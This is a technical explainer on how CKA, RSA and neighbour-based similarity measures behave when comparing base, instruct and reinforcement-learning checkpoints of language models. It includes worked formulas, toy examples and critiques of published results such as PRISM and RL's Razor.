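# Baselines for interpreting high representational similarity between related model checkpoints

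## What CKA and RSA compare in two checkpoints of one model

Representational similarity measures compare the internal activity of two systems that process the same inputs. Neuroscientists developed one such measure, representational similarity analysis (RSA), to compare brain recordings with computer models. Machine-learning researchers later adopted another, centred kernel alignment (CKA), to compare artificial neural networks. Each measure gives a single number, and the maximum score of 1 means that the two systems arrange the inputs in the same pattern.

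Researchers now use both CKA and RSA to track how training changes a language model. Developers first pretrain the model on a very large body of text, which produces a base model that continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then turns the base model into an instruct model, which answers questions and follows instructions. Post-training can include supervised fine-tuning on example answers, training on human preferences (often by reinforcement learning from human feedback, RLHF) and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. A checkpoint is the model's weights saved at any point in this process. Two checkpoints are related if one comes from further training of the other, or if both come from further training of the same earlier checkpoint.

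Base and instruct checkpoints of one model often score close to 1 on CKA and RSA, but whether this means post-training left the representation unchanged depends on what the two measures compare. Jeong (2026) makes this inference in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, concluding from base-instruct correlations as high as 0.985 for a set of emotion concepts that five of six model families show "negligible RLHF-induced geometric change". *PRISM* (2026) similarly infers from CKA values above 0.998 that reinforcement learning preserves a model's representational geometry.

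### From texts to a representation matrix

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector of numbers, called its activations, for every token. The architecture fixes the length of this vector, d. The models that Jeong examined have between 24 and 32 layers, and d is 1,152 in the smallest model and 4,096 in the two largest.

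A researcher compares two checkpoints by running the same n texts through both, reading the activations at a chosen layer, and reducing each text to one vector. *PRISM* averages over all the tokens of a text, while Jeong takes the last token. The vectors form the rows of a representation matrix with n rows and d columns, called X for the earlier checkpoint and Y for the later one. Row 5 of X and row 5 of Y belong to the same text. *PRISM* uses 200 prompts, so n is 200. A row can also stand for a concept. Jeong averages the vectors of several passages about each of 21 emotions (counting "neutral" as one), then subtracts the overall mean, so n is 21.

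Subtracting X from Y makes sense only if each column plays the same part in both systems, and no such matching of columns exists between a brain and a computer model. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed RSA in *Representational similarity analysis* to get around this problem. RSA describes each system by the dissimilarities among its own responses, then compares the descriptions. CKA uses the same idea. Both measures turn each n-by-d matrix into an n-by-n table of relations between inputs and compare only the tables.

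### The formulas

RSA as language-model researchers use it usually starts from cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors and not on their lengths:

$$\cos(x_i, x_j) = \frac{x_i \cdot x_j}{\|x_i\|\,\|x_j\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Cosine distance is one minus this value. The representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM) holds the distance between every pair of inputs. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes the RDM as a record of which distinctions a representation emphasises and which it plays down. The matrix is symmetric and its diagonal is zero, so for n inputs, n(n−1)/2 entries contain all the information, or 210 for Jeong's 21 emotions.

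RSA lists those entries for each model, as u and v, and correlates the two lists. The Pearson version is

$$r(u,v) = \frac{\sum_k (u_k-\bar u)(v_k-\bar v)}{\sqrt{\sum_k (u_k-\bar u)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k (v_k-\bar v)^2}}$$

The Spearman version replaces every distance with its rank, then applies the same formula. Papers differ in whether they use Pearson or Spearman, and the choice can make a large difference. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) applies Spearman to the 15 cosine distances among six emotions, while *From Associations to Activations* (2026) applies Pearson to cosine similarities between words. Using similarities instead of distances makes no difference, as *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) notes in a footnote.

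Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced CKA as a measure for neural networks, though the statistic is older: in its linear form it equals the RV coefficient, which statisticians have had since 1976. The calculation begins by centring, that is, subtracting from each column its mean over the n inputs. The Gram matrix K = XXᵀ then holds the inner product of every pair of rows, and L = YYᵀ does the same for the other checkpoint. An inner product is large when two vectors are long and point the same way, so the Gram matrix keeps the lengths that cosine distance throws away. Linear CKA treats each Gram matrix as one long list of n² numbers and takes the cosine between the two lists:

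$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} L_{ij}^2}} = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

The subscript F marks the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The right-hand form gives the same value from products between columns. Its numerator is a sum of squares, so linear CKA cannot fall below 0.

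Two published CKA values are comparable only if both were computed with the same version of CKA. In *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field*, Cloos, Yang and Cueva (2024) needed 12 labels to distinguish the versions of CKA in five code repositories, and these versions gave widely different scores on the same pair of datasets.

### Four texts in two dimensions

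Suppose that A and B are texts about medicine, C and D are texts about cooking, and the layer has only two coordinates.

| Text | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| B | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| C | (−3, 1) | (−3, −1) |
| D | (−3, −1) | (−3, 1) |

The first coordinate separates the two topics in both checkpoints. The second is smaller and marks some other property. It is positive for A and C in the base model, and for A and D in the instruct model. C and D have therefore swapped vectors, while the other vectors are the same in both checkpoints. Every column sums to zero, so centring changes nothing, and every vector has length √10.

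| Pair | Inner product, base | Inner product, instruct | Cosine distance, base | Cosine distance, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 8 | 8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C–D | 8 | 8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| A–C | −8 | −10 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| B–D | −8 | −10 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| A–D | −10 | −8 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| B–C | −10 | −8 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

For RSA, the six distances average 1.333 in each model, and the deviations from that mean are −1.133, 0.467 and 0.667, each occurring twice. The products of matching deviations add up to 3.813 and the squares add up to 3.893 for each model, so the Pearson correlation is 3.813/3.893 = 0.979. The Spearman correlation uses ranks instead, and tied distances share the average of their ranks. Down the table, the base ranks are 1.5, 1.5, 3.5, 3.5, 5.5, 5.5 and the instruct ranks are 1.5, 1.5, 5.5, 5.5, 3.5, 3.5. The products of the rank deviations add up to 8 and the squares add up to 16 for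 each model, so the Spearman correlation is 8/16 = 0.5.

For CKA, all four diagonal entries of each Gram matrix are 10, and each inner product from the table appears twice off the diagonal. The products of matching entries in the two matrices sum to 4×100 + 4×64 + 8×80 = 1,296. The squared entries of each matrix sum to 1,312, so CKA is 1,296/1,312 = 0.988.

The same change therefore scores 0.99, 0.98 or 0.5, depending on the measure. Spearman gives the lowest score because ranks treat the step from 1.8 to 2.0 as equal to the step from 0.2 to 1.8. The Pearson and CKA scores stay close to 1 because the large first coordinate, which did not change, supplies most of every inner product. Yet across the four texts, the new second coordinate has zero correlation with the old one. If a later layer made the model answer when the second coordinate was positive and refuse when it was negative, the model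 would now refuse C and answer D. This invented example shows only that such a change is possible, and how often post-training causes one has to be measured.

### What the measures ignore

Applying the same rotation to all the vectors of one checkpoint preserves their lengths and the angles between them, so linear CKA and RSA on cosine distances do not change. Reflecting the vectors, reordering the columns, or scaling every activation by the same factor also leaves both measures unchanged. Doubling every activation, for example, multiplies each inner product by four, but the denominator of CKA cancels that factor.

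A constant shift (the same vector added to every row) does not affect CKA, because CKA centres the data. It leaves cosine-based RSA unchanged only if the researcher has subtracted the mean first, as Jeong does. Without that step, adding 10 to the first coordinate of all four base vectors in the example reduces the cosine distance between A and C from 1.8 to 0.002. The Spearman correlation between the original and shifted RDMs is then exactly 0, while CKA between the original and shifted vectors is 1.

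RSA also misses any linear change applied to a whole RDM, because such a change does not affect the correlation between RDMs. Jeong makes this point to explain why rescaling the distances cannot repair a misleading comparison. If post-training shrank all the distances between concepts to a tenth, RSA would still return 1. Whether rotation affects RSA depends on the distance used to build the RDM. According to *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), the original proposal built the RDM using Pearson correlation between activity patterns. That correlation subtracts each vector's average over its own coordinates, and rotation changes this average, so it can also change the RDM.

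Kornblith and colleagues designed CKA to ignore the order of a layer's neurons, because reordering them leaves the network's function intact. They rejected the wider invariance of older methods such as canonical correlation analysis, which also ignore any invertible linear map, including stretching and shearing. When the number of coordinates d is at least the number of inputs n, such a map can carry any n linearly independent points onto any other such set, so a measure that ignores it gives every full-rank representation the same score. Language models meet this condition. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, has 4,096 coordinates per layer, while *PRISM* has 200 prompts. CKA avoids the problem because it depends on the relative size of different directions in activation space, giving more weight to those along which the inputs vary widely.

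Insensitivity to rotation is a drawback when comparing related checkpoints. An instruct model starts from the base model's weights, so its columns start with the roles they had in the base model. A tool that reads a property along a fixed direction in the base model relies on those roles. If post-training had rotated the whole layer, CKA would still be 1, but the tool would fail. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* reports the cosine between matching vectors in their original coordinates separately from CKA and RSA.

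Orthogonal Procrustes distance, which also recurs in the literature on checkpoints, is the sum of squared differences that remain after rotating one matrix to match the other as closely as possible. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, compute it on centred matrices of equal norm, where it ranges from 0 (identical up to rotation) to 2. The toy pair above scores 0.2.

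Neighbour overlap, or mutual k-nearest neighbours, is the share of each input's k closest inputs that is the same in both models. In the toy pair, the overlap is complete for k = 1, but for k = 2 only one of each text's two neighbours is the same. *RL's Razor* (2025) describes CKNNA, which is CKA restricted to pairs of inputs that are among each other's k nearest neighbours in both models.

### Four claims that rest on one number

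Researchers use a high CKA or RSA score to support at least four claims: that two models are related, that they arrange inputs similarly, that post-training changed little, and that the models behave alike. These claims are logically separate, and each needs its own comparison.

Jeong takes a correlation of 0.92 between two generations of Llama models as a sign that family identity survives in the geometry of emotion concepts. This is a claim about descent, so supporting it requires scores, computed in the same way, for models that have no common ancestor. If those models score about as high, the correlation is little evidence of descent.

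The claim closest to what CKA and RSA compute is that two models arrange inputs alike. But part of a score can come from the shape of the data and the number of inputs, regardless of how the texts are paired. Testing the claim therefore requires comparing the score with a permutation null, the distribution of scores after shuffling the pairing of texts between X and Y. A score well above that distribution supports the claim only for those texts at that layer.

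A CKA or RSA score of 0.98 does not by itself show that post-training changed little, because the score has no unit. It needs to be compared with the score for a second change of known kind, such as a random fine-tune, which is a checkpoint trained from the same start, by a similar amount, on data unrelated to the behaviour under study. The original pair must also differ only in post-training. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) acknowledges that every difference it finds between models confounds training stage with model family and developer, and proposes running the same procedure on an instruction-tuned sibling of its base model.

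Showing that two checkpoints behave similarly requires measuring their outputs. Klabunde and colleagues note that if two models give clearly different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the difference. They also note that high similarity on a representational measure does not imply similar outputs, because the measure may ignore the differences that matter. Jeong's data include an example, though from unrelated models. Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B sit at opposite ends of a compliance test, but their emotion RDMs correlate at 0.81. Jeong reads this as evidence that the behavioural difference arises downstream of a shared emotion representation. The result is equally compatible with a difference inside the representation that a correlation over 210 distances is too coarse to detect.

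## Published scores, and how they depend on inputs, layer and measure

For pairs of checkpoints with a common ancestor, studies from 2025 and 2026 report similarity scores from about 0.05 to 0.9999. Some of that spread occurs because some training methods change a model more than others. But the score for a single pair also depends on the texts, the layer, how the researcher turns a text into rows, and the measure. A statement such as "reinforcement learning preserves the geometry" is hard to interpret without those four details.

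### CKA above 0.999 across reinforcement learning

*PRISM* reports some of the highest scores. Its CKA analysis covers three models of about 8 billion parameters: Granite-3.3, LLaMA-3.1 and Nemotron-H, which combines attention layers with Mamba layers. *PRISM* trained the base version of each model on about 27 billion tokens of web text, maths, code, science and chat. This stage is called mid-training because it comes between pretraining and reinforcement learning, which *PRISM* then applied on maths, code and science problems.

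The stages were compared using linear CKA at every layer, with one averaged vector for each of 200 texts. CKA was computed separately for Wikipedia articles, C4 (a collection of web pages) and GSM8K (school-level maths word problems). Behaviour was measured as the share of correct answers when the model was sampled eight times on each of 200 problems from MATH500, a harder maths test. The table gives the lowest CKA at any layer between the mid-trained checkpoint and the checkpoint after reinforcement learning (RL), along with the MATH500 pass rates of both.

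| Model | CKA, Wikipedia | CKA, C4 | CKA, GSM8K | MATH500 before RL | MATH500 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9997 | 75.5% | 79.5% |
| LLaMA-3.1 | 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.9996 | 43.1% | 64.6% |
| Nemotron-H | 0.9999 | 0.9998 | 0.9993 | 61.6% | 83.0% |

The paper concludes that the gains come from adjustments within the geometry that mid-training created. The similarity scores are stable, with a standard deviation of at most 0.0001 across 20 random subsets of 100 texts. Granite's behaviour changed more than its small gain on MATH500 suggests. Its score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of expert-level science questions, rose from 29.1 to 51.5 when both training stages included science.

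These scores start from a mid-trained checkpoint rather than a base model. Its mid-training data included chat conversations and worked reasoning, so it had already learned much of what separates an instruct model from a base model. The same study found much lower scores between the base and final models. On GSM8K, CKA between the base and mid-trained versions of Nemotron-H falls to about 0.41 at layer 48, and the curve for the base model against the final model is nearly identical.

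Mid-training is therefore a useful baseline for the reinforcement learning step. On the same texts and with the same formula, reinforcement learning rearranged the representations of the inputs far less than mid-training did. It also moved Nemotron-H's weights by only 0.03% of their overall size, compared with 11.2% for mid-training. So the high similarity score does show that reinforcement learning was a small step compared with mid-training.

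Ranking the two training steps by CKA would put their effects on accuracy in the wrong order. Mid-training took CKA down to 0.41 and lowered Nemotron-H's MATH500 pass rate from 66.6% to 61.6%. Reinforcement learning left CKA at 0.9993 or above but raised the pass rate to 83.0%, a change about four times as large. Mid-training did have a large effect on response length, raising the median from 452 to 1,928 tokens.

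CKA between the base and mid-trained checkpoints is nearly the same, layer by layer, as CKA between the base and final checkpoints. The paper takes this as further confirmation that all the representational change comes from mid-training, but the agreement follows from the high CKA between the mid-trained and final checkpoints, so it adds no independent evidence. CKA is the cosine of an angle between two Gram matrices, and such angles obey the triangle inequality. The CKA of 0.9993 between the mid-trained and final checkpoints corresponds to an angle of about 2.1 degrees, and the CKA of 0.41 between the base and mid-trained checkpoints corresponds to about 65.8 degrees. The angle between the base and final checkpoints must then lie between 63.7 and 67.9 degrees, which puts their CKA between about 0.38 and 0.44.

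The CKA analysis includes only the three pairings of base, mid-trained and final checkpoints, and no random fine-tune. Another set of checkpoints, trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to base models without mid-training, could have served as a partial comparison. For Granite, this changed the weights by 0.04% of their size, compared with 0.03% in the full pipeline, but the final maths score was about 37 points lower. If CKA across that run were also above 0.999, it would not distinguish reinforcement learning that worked well from reinforcement learning that worked poorly.

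*PRISM* also describes the updates from reinforcement learning as sparse, because only about 5% of the parameters changed by more than 1%. This makes the preserved geometry look like the result of a targeted edit. *RL's Razor* attributes the sparse updates in its own experiments to training with bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that rounds away very small weight changes. Repeating the training in 32-bit precision gave the same performance without the sparsity. Sparsity in the saved weights is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning selects a small part of the network to change.

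### The same two checkpoints on different texts and at different layers

The measured similarity between base and mid-trained checkpoints can depend heavily on the input text. At Granite's last layer, CKA is about 0.63 on GSM8K and about 0.89 on both Wikipedia and C4, using the same checkpoints and formula. The same training would therefore appear to cause a moderate change if a researcher used only Wikipedia, but a large one if they used maths problems.

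But maths problems do not always give the lowest score. For LLaMA-3.1, the lowest value is about 0.71 on C4, compared with about 0.78 on GSM8K. The paper suggests that the difference between models reflects their pretraining data, but this could not be checked without access to that data. Without a way to predict which texts will reveal a change, a claim that representations are preserved needs evidence from several kinds of text, including the kind on which behaviour changed. The finding that reinforcement learning leaves CKA above 0.999 on all three kinds is therefore stronger evidence of preservation than a single score would be.

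Scores differ just as much between layers. Nemotron-H has 52 layers, and on GSM8K its CKA recovers from 0.41 at layer 48 to about 0.75 at the last layer. LLaMA-3.1 recovers from 0.71 at layer 29 to about 0.90 at the last layer, while Granite has its lowest score at the last layer. Measuring only the last layer would therefore miss the largest change in Nemotron-H and LLaMA-3.1. An average over layers would partly hide a drop confined to a few of them. The minimum over layers is a stricter test of a claim that nothing changed, and *PRISM* applies this test to reinforcement learning.

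The exact values for Granite are uncertain. *PRISM* reports 0.63 on GSM8K and 0.89 on C4 at the last layer in its main text, but a figure caption in its appendix gives minima over all layers of 0.55 and 0.94. The two C4 values cannot both be right, since the minimum cannot exceed the last-layer value. Both sets of values show a much larger change on maths problems than on web text.

### Nearest neighbours change more than the overall arrangement

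*RL's Razor* compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, using a measure that concentrates on neighbouring inputs. The experiments start from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which the paper calls the base model, though it is already an instruct model. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned new tasks, such as answering chemistry questions, from fixed example answers, which for the maths and science tasks came from stronger models. In reinforcement learning, it learned the tasks from its own answers, with a reward for each correct one.

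Models from both methods that had reached similar accuracy on the new task were then each compared with the starting model on random Wikipedia paragraphs. CKNNA, the version of CKA restricted to mutual near neighbours, was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning. Each training method serves as a reference for the other, and because the models were matched on accuracy, the gap cannot come from one having learned the new task better. The score of 0.56 also shows that related checkpoints do not always score close to 1.

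Supervised fine-tuning also made the model forget more. As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on unrelated benchmarks fell substantially, whereas under reinforcement learning they hardly changed. Another experiment in the paper weakens the inference that the representational change caused the forgetting. A small image classifier was trained many times with several methods, to find quantities that predicted how much it forgot. The distance its activations had moved explained 52% to 55% of the variation, while the divergence between the old and new output probabilities, measured on the new task, explained 96%. Activation distance also followed a different curve for each training method, so the same distance went with different amounts of forgetting. The result favours measuring outputs directly when the question is about behaviour, although these were plain distances in a three-layer network,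 and CKNNA in a language model might do better.

*RL's Razor* reports a score of 0.94 for reinforcement learning, and *PRISM* reports 0.9993. The gap could come from the different measures or from the different strength of the training. *PRISM* used a learning rate of 0.0000005 and a penalty for moving away from a reference model, while *RL's Razor* used learning rates 20 to 100 times higher and no penalty. Neither paper separates the effect of the measure from the effect of the training.

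Chan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?*, come closer to isolating the measure, because they apply several to the same checkpoints and texts. They call their method Hierarchical Representation Similarity Analysis, and it compares two models at three levels:

- **Coordinates.** Does each column of activations play the same part in both models? The authors correlate matching columns, and also find the rotation that best maps one model onto the other and check how far it mixes columns.
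- **Geometry.** Do the models arrange inputs in the same pattern? Linear CKA tests the overall pattern, and neighbour overlap tests whether each input keeps the same nearest neighbours.
- **Function.** Does a simple classifier trained on one model's activations still work on the other's? The authors train a linear classifier to recognise the topics of news articles, then apply it unchanged to the second model.

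The main analysis uses two pairs of models with 1.5 billion parameters. To show the effect of supervised fine-tuning, it compares Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a reasoning model trained from it. It then compares the same DeepSeek model with ProRL, a version that Nvidia trained for an unusually long time, to show the effect of reinforcement learning on checkable answers. All three models process the same step-by-step (chain-of-thought) solutions, and each token supplies one row of the representation matrix.

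Linear CKA stays high across reinforcement learning and drops across supervised fine-tuning (these values are published as heatmaps, without a table of numbers). Neighbour overlap, averaged over layers, falls well below 1 in both cases.

| Training between the two checkpoints | 5 neighbours | 10 neighbours | 50 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.132 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.455 | 0.484 | 0.577 |

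These values are lower than the share of neighbours in common, because Chan and colleagues divide the number of neighbours in both lists by the number in either. If three of five neighbours match, the two lists contain seven different tokens between them, and the score is 3/7, or 0.43. A score of 0.455 means that roughly three of a token's five nearest neighbours stayed the same across reinforcement learning. After supervised fine-tuning, the score corresponds to about one in two tokens keeping a single neighbour.

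CKNNA treats lost neighbours differently. In the formula in *RL's Razor*, a pair that was close before training and distant afterwards drops out of both the numerator and the denominator. A CKNNA of 0.94 therefore means that the pairs that remained neighbours kept similar inner products, but it does not directly count how many pairs remained. Although both measures concern neighbours, 0.94 and 0.455 are not on the same scale.

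Chan and colleagues interpret their results as showing that reinforcement learning keeps the global geometry but reorganises local neighbourhoods. Both can happen because CKA depends mostly on large distances, and a small shift that barely affects those distances can still change which of several close tokens is the closest. The coordinates were also mostly stable, but drifted in the ProRL pair, where training went on longest.

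The local reorganisation made little difference to the benchmark scores of embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for search and comparison. Four pairs of embedding models, trained with the same recipe from the checkpoints before and after reinforcement learning, differed by no more than 0.7 points on any average benchmark score. For the pair in the neighbour analysis, the largest difference was 0.45 points. So checkpoints can differ in about two of every five nearest neighbours and still be about equally good starting points for this task. That is a reason not to treat a low neighbour score as proof of an important change, just as a high CKA score does not rule one out.

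The paper calls the local change irreversible because the extra training raised CKA between the two models but did not restore the neighbours. Overlap at 5 neighbours was 0.455 before the extra training and 0.451 after it. It is safer to conclude only that this particular training did not restore the neighbours. Two embedding models trained from the same checkpoint with different random seeds might also disagree about many neighbours, and their overlap would show how high the score could reasonably have been. The paper also suggests, as a hypothesis, that reinforcement learning groups related reasoning steps together.

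### One row per text or one row per token

The token positions from which a researcher reads activations also limit what a score can detect. *PRISM* averages activations across tokens, Jeong uses the last token, and Chan and colleagues keep a row for every token. If training changes the activations at one token in a 100-token text, the average changes by only a hundredth as much. A score based on the last token reflects the change only if it happens there or affects the last token through later layers. With one row per token, the changed row is compared directly, but it is only one of the text's 100 rows.

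Averaging works well for testing whether two models arrange whole texts by subject in the same way, but poorly for finding a change at one decisive point, such as the token where a model begins to answer or refuse. The published results do not show how much averaging obscures such changes in practice. *PRISM* and Chan and colleagues differ in models, texts and training as well as in pooling, so the contrast between their findings cannot be attributed to pooling alone.

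### A model reading its own text

The CKA comparisons in *PRISM* and *RL's Razor* use text that the checkpoints did not write, whereas an instruct model in use spends much of its time processing text it has just written. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) gives evidence, mostly from experiments on Llama-3.1-70B, that this difference matters.

At each token, a language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the entropy of these probabilities measures how uncertain the prediction is. Entropy is near 0 when one token has almost all the probability. For the instruct model, median entropy was 0.02 on its own chat responses and 1.74 on C4 web text, which is the entropy of a choice among about six equally likely tokens. Chat responses may be easier to predict than web pages, so in a second test, five instruct models read one another's answers to the same 20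 questions. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on those of any other model. The base version of Llama did not have lower entropy on its instruct version's answers than on the other models' answers.

G. and Lindsey chose eight quantities related to entropy and surprise, such as how improbable the latest token was according to the model's previous prediction. For each quantity, they sorted the activations at layer 21 by its value, divided them into bins, and averaged the activations in each bin. The averages form a curve through activation space from low values of the quantity to high ones. They drew these curves for the base model reading web text, the instruct model reading the same web text, and the instruct model reading its own responses. They compared the curves using the cosine between matching bins, which tests whether the curves run in the same directions, and linear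 CKA, which tests whether they have the same shape.

| Comparison with the base model on web text | Cosine | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct model on web text | 0.33 to 0.74 for seven quantities, 0.07 for the eighth | low for only one quantity (0.19) |
| Instruct model on its own responses | −0.06 to −0.38 for all eight | at least 0.79 for six quantities, 0.16 and 0.23 for the others |

Post-training left most of these directions roughly in place on web text. On the model's own responses, none of them pointed the same way as in the base model. CKA still remained fairly high there for six of the eight, so a researcher who looked only at CKA would have missed most of the difference.

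High CKA is also easier to reach here than in a comparison of ordinary texts, because each row is a bin and the bins have a natural order. Suppose the bin averages lay on a straight line in each model, with the same spacing. If t is the column of centred positions along the line, the centred matrices are X = taᵀ and Y = tbᵀ, where a and b are the directions of the two lines. Both Gram matrices are then multiples of ttᵀ, so CKA is exactly 1 whatever the angle between a and b. The real curves bend, which lets CKA fall below 1, but values of 0.79 and above show little more than that both models order the bins along a smooth curve.

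The paper is inconsistent about how well the shape of the representations is preserved. Its main text reports cosines near zero across all 80 layers and CKA of only 0.2 to 0.5 for the base model against the instruct model on its own responses. The appendix gives the higher CKA values at layer 21 shown above. Both sets of results show that the directions differ.

The comparison also changes the model, the kind of text and the chat format all at once. G. and Lindsey therefore ran a control that kept the instruct model and the chat format fixed. They compared conversations containing the model's own responses with the sameky conversations after replacing those responses with text from a smaller Qwen model. The directions were still nearly as far apart as before. This makes the chat format an unlikely explanation and suggests that the source of the responses explains the result.

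The experiment does not test the base model on the instruct model's responses, so it does not show that post-training created the separate directions. The base model might also represent such text differently from web pages. The entropy results suggest that post-training is responsible, because the base model's predictions showed no special response to the same text, but these results concern outputs rather than directions.

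Not all of the differing directions affect what the model does. When G. and Lindsey pushed the activations along the entropy curve, over a range of 0.93, the output entropy moved by only 0.04 in chat. Pushing along the surprise curve had a much larger effect, roughly as large as the curve's range. A changed direction therefore needs this kind of test before it can count as an explanation for changed behaviour.

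These findings expose a gap in the evidence from *PRISM*. It measures pass rates on responses that the models generated, which had a median length above 1,000 tokens after mid-training. Its CKA scores instead come from texts given to the models as input, which for GSM8K are the questions. A researcher could fill this gap by collecting responses from both the mid-trained and final checkpoints, then running all of them through both. The CKA scores would then describe the kind of text on which accuracy rose.

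## Why related checkpoints score close to 1 even when something has changed

A CKA score near 1 is good evidence that the largest differences between inputs survived training, but weak evidence about the smaller ones. The drop in CKA scales with the square of the change in the Gram matrix, and each direction in activation space contributes to that matrix in proportion to its variance. A direction with a tenth of another's variance therefore has about a hundredth of the effect on the score.

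### A small change costs only its square

Let K and L be the centred Gram matrices of the earlier and later checkpoints, each treated as one long list of numbers. Any L can be split into a rescaled copy of K and a remainder E at right angles to K:

$$L = sK + E, \qquad \langle K, E\rangle = 0$$

The inner product of K and L is then s‖K‖², because E contributes nothing to it. By Pythagoras, ‖L‖² = s²‖K‖² + ‖E‖². Putting both into the formula for CKA gives

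$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{s\|K\|^2}{\|K\|\sqrt{s^2\|K\|^2+\|E\|^2}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+e^2}} \approx 1-\frac{e^2}{2}, \qquad e=\frac{\|E\|}{s\|K\|}$$

Here e is the relative size of the change, leaving out any overall rescaling. It is also the tangent of the angle between the two Gram matrices.

| CKA | Relative change e | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 1.4% | 0.8° |
| 0.999 | 4.5% | 2.6° |
| 0.99 | 14% | 8.1° |
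| 0.95 | 33% | 18° |
| 0.9 | 48% | 26° |

A score of 0.999 allows a change of 4.5%, although it looks like a change of only 0.1%. *PRISM*'s lowest score across reinforcement learning, 0.9993, allows 3.7%. Each additional 9 after the decimal point reduces the allowed change by a factor of only about 3.2, the square root of 10.

*AttnDiff* (2026) measures both quantities on real models. The method identifies models descended from a known one by recording how their attention patterns respond when one key word in a sentence changes. It uses 60 pairs of sentences and compares the resulting matrices with linear CKA. For descendants of Llama-2-7B, the relative change ε in the Gram matrix, this time including rescaling, was:

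| Descendant of Llama-2-7B | Change in Gram matrix, ε | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Task-Llama-2-7B (merged model) | 4.1% | 0.9996 |
| WizardMath-7B (fine-tuned) | 7.8% | 0.9985 |
| CodeLlama-7B (fine-tuned) | 16.3% | 0.9890 |
| Llemma-7B (fine-tuned) | 17.7% | 0.9856 |

*AttnDiff* proves that 1 − CKA is at most 2ε², where ε is the relative size of the change in the Gram matrix. The true limit is about ε²/2, because such a change can turn the matrix by at most an angle whose sine is ε. Changing the Gram matrix by about a sixth therefore still leaves CKA at 0.99. The matrices in *AttnDiff* describe attention rather than a layer's activations, but the arithmetic is the same.

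The same geometry compresses differences between scores near the top of the scale. Reducing an angle from 60 to 55 degrees raises CKA by 0.074, but reducing it from 5 degrees to 0 raises it by only 0.004. This may partly explain a result in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), which compares 64 vision models on 23 sets of images. Pairs of models with very high average CKA had scores that varied little between image sets, while pairs in the middle of the range varied most. The paper concluded that the variation was not an artefact of the measure, after finding that nonlinear CKA and Spearman RSA agreed closely with linear CKA. But those two measures are also cosines, so they compress high scores in the same way. Compression cannot explain why pairs with very low scores also varied little.

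### Directions count by the square of their variance

Principal components are perpendicular directions in activation space, ordered by how much the inputs vary along them. Each component i has an eigenvalue λᵢ, proportional to the variance along it, and a list uᵢ of the inputs' positions along it, scaled to length 1. The centred Gram matrix is a sum over components:

$$K=\sum_i \lambda_i u_i u_i^\top, \qquad \|K\|_F^2=\sum_i \lambda_i^2$$

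The second equation holds because the lists uᵢ are at right angles to one another. Suppose that training deletes component k and leaves everything else alone. Then L is K without its k-th term. The inner product of K and L is the sum of the squared eigenvalues that remain, which is also ‖L‖². CKA is therefore ‖L‖²/(‖K‖‖L‖), or ‖L‖/‖K‖:

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\sqrt{1-\frac{\lambda_k^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}}$$

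Suppose one component holds 50% of a layer's variance, and a different direction that holds 1% is deleted. The large component alone contributes 0.5² = 0.25 to the sum in the denominator, so the fraction is at most 0.01²/0.25 = 0.0004, and CKA is at least √(1 − 0.0004) ≈ 0.9998. A later layer could no longer recover anything about the deleted direction, but the score would round to 1.000.

The result is more striking when many small components disappear together. In the next table, one component holds half the variance and fifty others hold 1% each. The last column gives the normalised Bures similarity (NBS), which is the cosine between the two representations after the best rotation of one onto the other. After components are deleted, NBS equals the square root of the share of variance that remains.

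| What training deletes | Share of variance lost | CKA | NBS |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small component | 1% | 0.9998 | 0.995 |
| Ten small components | 10% | 0.998 | 0.949 |
| All fifty small components | 50% | 0.990 | 0.707 |
| The one large component | 50% | 0.140 | 0.707 |

Half of the variance is deleted in each of the last two rows, but CKA is 0.99 in one and 0.14 in the other. If the half made up of fifty small components were spread over 500 instead, deleting all of it would leave CKA at 0.999.

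The formula also shows what a high score does rule out. If the later checkpoint has completely lost component k, CKA cannot exceed the value above, whatever else training changed. Turning this around, a CKA of c means that training has not deleted any component whose share of the variance is greater than

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-c^2}{P}}, \qquad P=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

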